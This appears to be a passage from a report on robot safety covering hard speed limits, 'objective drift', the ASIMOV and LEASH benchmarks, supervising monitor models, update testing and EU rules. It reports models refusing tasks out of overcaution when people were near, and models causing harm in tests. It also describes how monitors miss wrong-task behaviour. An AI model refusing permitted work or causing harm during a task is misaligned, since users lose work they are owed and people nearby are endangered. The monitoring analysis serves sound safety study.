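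The limits did not require retraining the policy, so a developer can replace the policy and keep the same limits. The guarantee holds only if the cameras do not make obstacles look smaller or further away than they are and if the motors follow the commanded speeds closely.

These controllers prevent the harms that engineers have listed and can measure. The filter needs the positions of the arm, its load and the obstacles, but not the instruction, so a robot that smoothly fetches the wrong cube may stay within every limit. The limits are still worth having, because they reduce the harm a wrong goal can cause. A parcel robot going to the wrong bench is less likely to injure someone at walking pace than at full speed.

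Engineers can sometimes add doing the wrong task to the list of faults that a safety system detects. A scanner at each bench could read the parcel's label and keep the gripper closed unless the label matched the bench. This would catch a robot that followed the lamp to the wrong bench, even if nobody had foreseen that error. The check works because a program can compare the delivery with a written order, but few household instructions come with anything so easy to check against.

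### Tests of robots' judgement about hazards

A controller that only measures distance will not stop a robot arm from lowering a phone into a bowl of water. Preventing this requires a model that can recognise phones and water and predict that water will damage the phone.

Google DeepMind has published a series of tests of this kind of judgement, called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* reported a top score of 84.3% on the first version for agreement with people's judgements. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*. They based 319 written scenarios and 287 short artificial videos on American hospital records of injuries, such as a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in his mouth. They also used 164 images to test whether a model could respect a particular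 robot's limits, for example by pointing only to objects that the robot could lift.

Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. The best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised risks 27 percentage points less often in videos than in text, and GPT-5 did so 40 points less often. In the tests of a robot's limits, models broke the stated constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They were therefore much better at describing danger than at applying a rule to what they saw. More reasoning time and extra training on examples of such reasoning both improved the results, but a robot may have to decide before the reasoning is finished.

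The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026 and tests a model that supervises a VLA rather than a model that answers questions. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the supervising model must refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, keep the VLA from attempting tasks that are infeasible or unlike its training, and ask people for help when an instruction or scene is unclear. The last two abilities are the most relevant to objective drift, because VLAs often repeat a practised routine when given a new task. But a supervising model could pass all four tests and still fail to detect that the VLA had put the wrong object on the shelf.

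Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's task and leaves the movements to a vision-language-action (VLA) model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stopped a humanoid when a person was near and had it resume once the area was clear. The model also judged which fifth of a task a robot had reached, and was right 57.4% of the time. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that its models' feature for stopping near people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the model's documentation forbids its use in safety-critical work. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, states that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model and does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

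In *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six current general-purpose models controlled a robot arm through 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. In one task, the robot had to move a cup to a coaster with a laptop in between. In another, a cat jumped into a laundry basket while the robot was lifting a dumbbell towards the basket. The models caused harm, or a clear risk of it, in 9% to 77% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. On the physical robot, some models became too cautious to do the tasks when people were present.

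The researchers then added a second model to check the instruction, each proposed action and each step that would be hard to undo, such as opening the gripper. It used the current camera images to assign each a safety score between 0 and 1, and the program blocked anything that scored at or below a threshold. This reduced harm for all six models, and four caused none on the physical robot. But if each of the 13 tasks ran only once, a model that caused no harm could still have a true harm rate of about one in five.

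Their scoring also shows how a safety test can miss objective drift. In most of the tasks, an attempt that harms nothing but does not carry out the instruction counts as "safe incomplete". A robot that gently put the wrong cup on the coaster would be classified the same way as one that never moved.

### Updating the policy

Stopping a robot leaves its policy unchanged, so correcting a wrong goal requires an update. Each update can introduce new faults because the same network controls every task, so training that changes how a robot reads labels may also change how it grips boxes. The old goal may also survive the update, as it partly did in the maze agents that trained on two goals in turn. Other software may depend on how the old version behaved, as Waymo's rule about priority vehicles depended on the old predictions.

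Developers look for such faults with regression tests, which repeat the old version's tests on the new one. A higher average score can hide new failures. If the old version handled 950 of 1,000 recorded situations correctly and the new one handles 960, the new version might have fixed 40 failures and introduced 30. Developers can find those 30 by comparing the two versions' results case by case. To detect objective drift, the tests should also record which task the robot carried out. Otherwise, a robot that used to drop parcels and now delivers them to the wrong place could appear to be failing in the same way as before.

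Ruling out rare faults takes many tests. If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a fault occurs less than once in 10,000 deliveries therefore takes about 30,000 deliveries without one. The trials also have to resemble real use, including cases where the wrong lamp is lit. A fixed set of tests covers only situations that somebody thought of or that have already gone wrong. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes automated systems that continually search for new weaknesses, and their findings can be added to the tests.

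Developers can also run the new version in the background while the old one controls the robot, and study the cases where the two disagree. This puts nobody at risk, but it does not show what would have happened if the robot had followed the new version.

Staged release gives the update to a few robots first. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 parcel robots, each making 100 deliveries a day, an update that sends one parcel in 10,000 to the wrong bench would cause about ten mistakes a day. It would cause about one a day if only 100 robots received it, and staff who checked every delivery would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake within three days. With only ten robots, reaching the same chance would take a month. If staff checked only one delivery in ten, these waits would be ten times as long.

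The first stage of a release must also include the conditions the update has to handle. Cars that received a driving update during the school holidays would meet hardly any school buses in a small first stage. If a fault appears, the company can restore the old version, provided it has kept it and can tolerate the return of the problem the update was meant to fix.

### What the rules require

| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 |
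|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Published; voluntary |
| ISO standard for robots that balance actively | In preparation |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems inside regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

ISO 10218:2025, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot and another on the installation around it. It covers emergency and protective stops, safe distances, and limits on speed and force, much as the independent controllers do. Jindal and colleagues note that engineers wrote such standards for traditional automation. The standards remain useful for learned robots because an arm can crush a hand whether code or a trained network moves it, but they include no test of whether the robot has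 learned the right task.

Two-legged robots fit these standards poorly because cutting the power can make them fall. ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively, including humanoids. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology.

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, reported that industry representatives asked for parts of the regulation to start later because many of the technical standards manufacturers need were not ready. According to Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, the start date did not change. Machines already on the market under the old directive by that date may stay on sale.

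The regulation prohibits control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" from making the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". The machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a policy that stays fixed between updates.

Because it refers to a "defined task", this rule comes closer to addressing objective drift than anything else in these laws. How much it restricts a robot depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. A robot that follows lamps stays within the definition "carries parcels to benches" but not within "carries each parcel to the bench on its order".

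For mobile machines that work autonomously, the regulation also requires a supervisory function where relevant. A supervisor must receive remote information about the machine's operation and warnings of dangerous situations, and must be able to stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not run when this function is off. The rule would require a warning to the parcel robot's supervisor if the robot was about to hit someone, but it does not clearly require one if the robot was heading for the wrong bench.

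Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess some, including machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform a safety function (Baker McKenzie, 2025). This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned software out of safety functions and use a conventional controller instead, which is also sound engineering. But if they do, no outsider has to examine the policy that decides what the robot does.

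Article 14 of the AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. These requirements cover both the over-trust that psychologists have found and robots that cannot safely stop where they are.

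The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these high-risk obligations. The dates in the table come from HumanXAI's *EU AI Act Delay* (2026), a guide to the political agreement that preceded the regulation. For AI built into machinery, as in most robots, Intertek expects the requirements to come through additional rules under the Machinery Regulation instead of directly through the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of the science until harmonised standards exist.

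The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant solely for automation, efficiency or convenience does not count, even inside a regulated machine. A policy that chooses which bench to visit would probably not count either. A customer whose robot delivered parcels safely but to the wrong benches would then have to rely mainly on the sales contract for a remedy.
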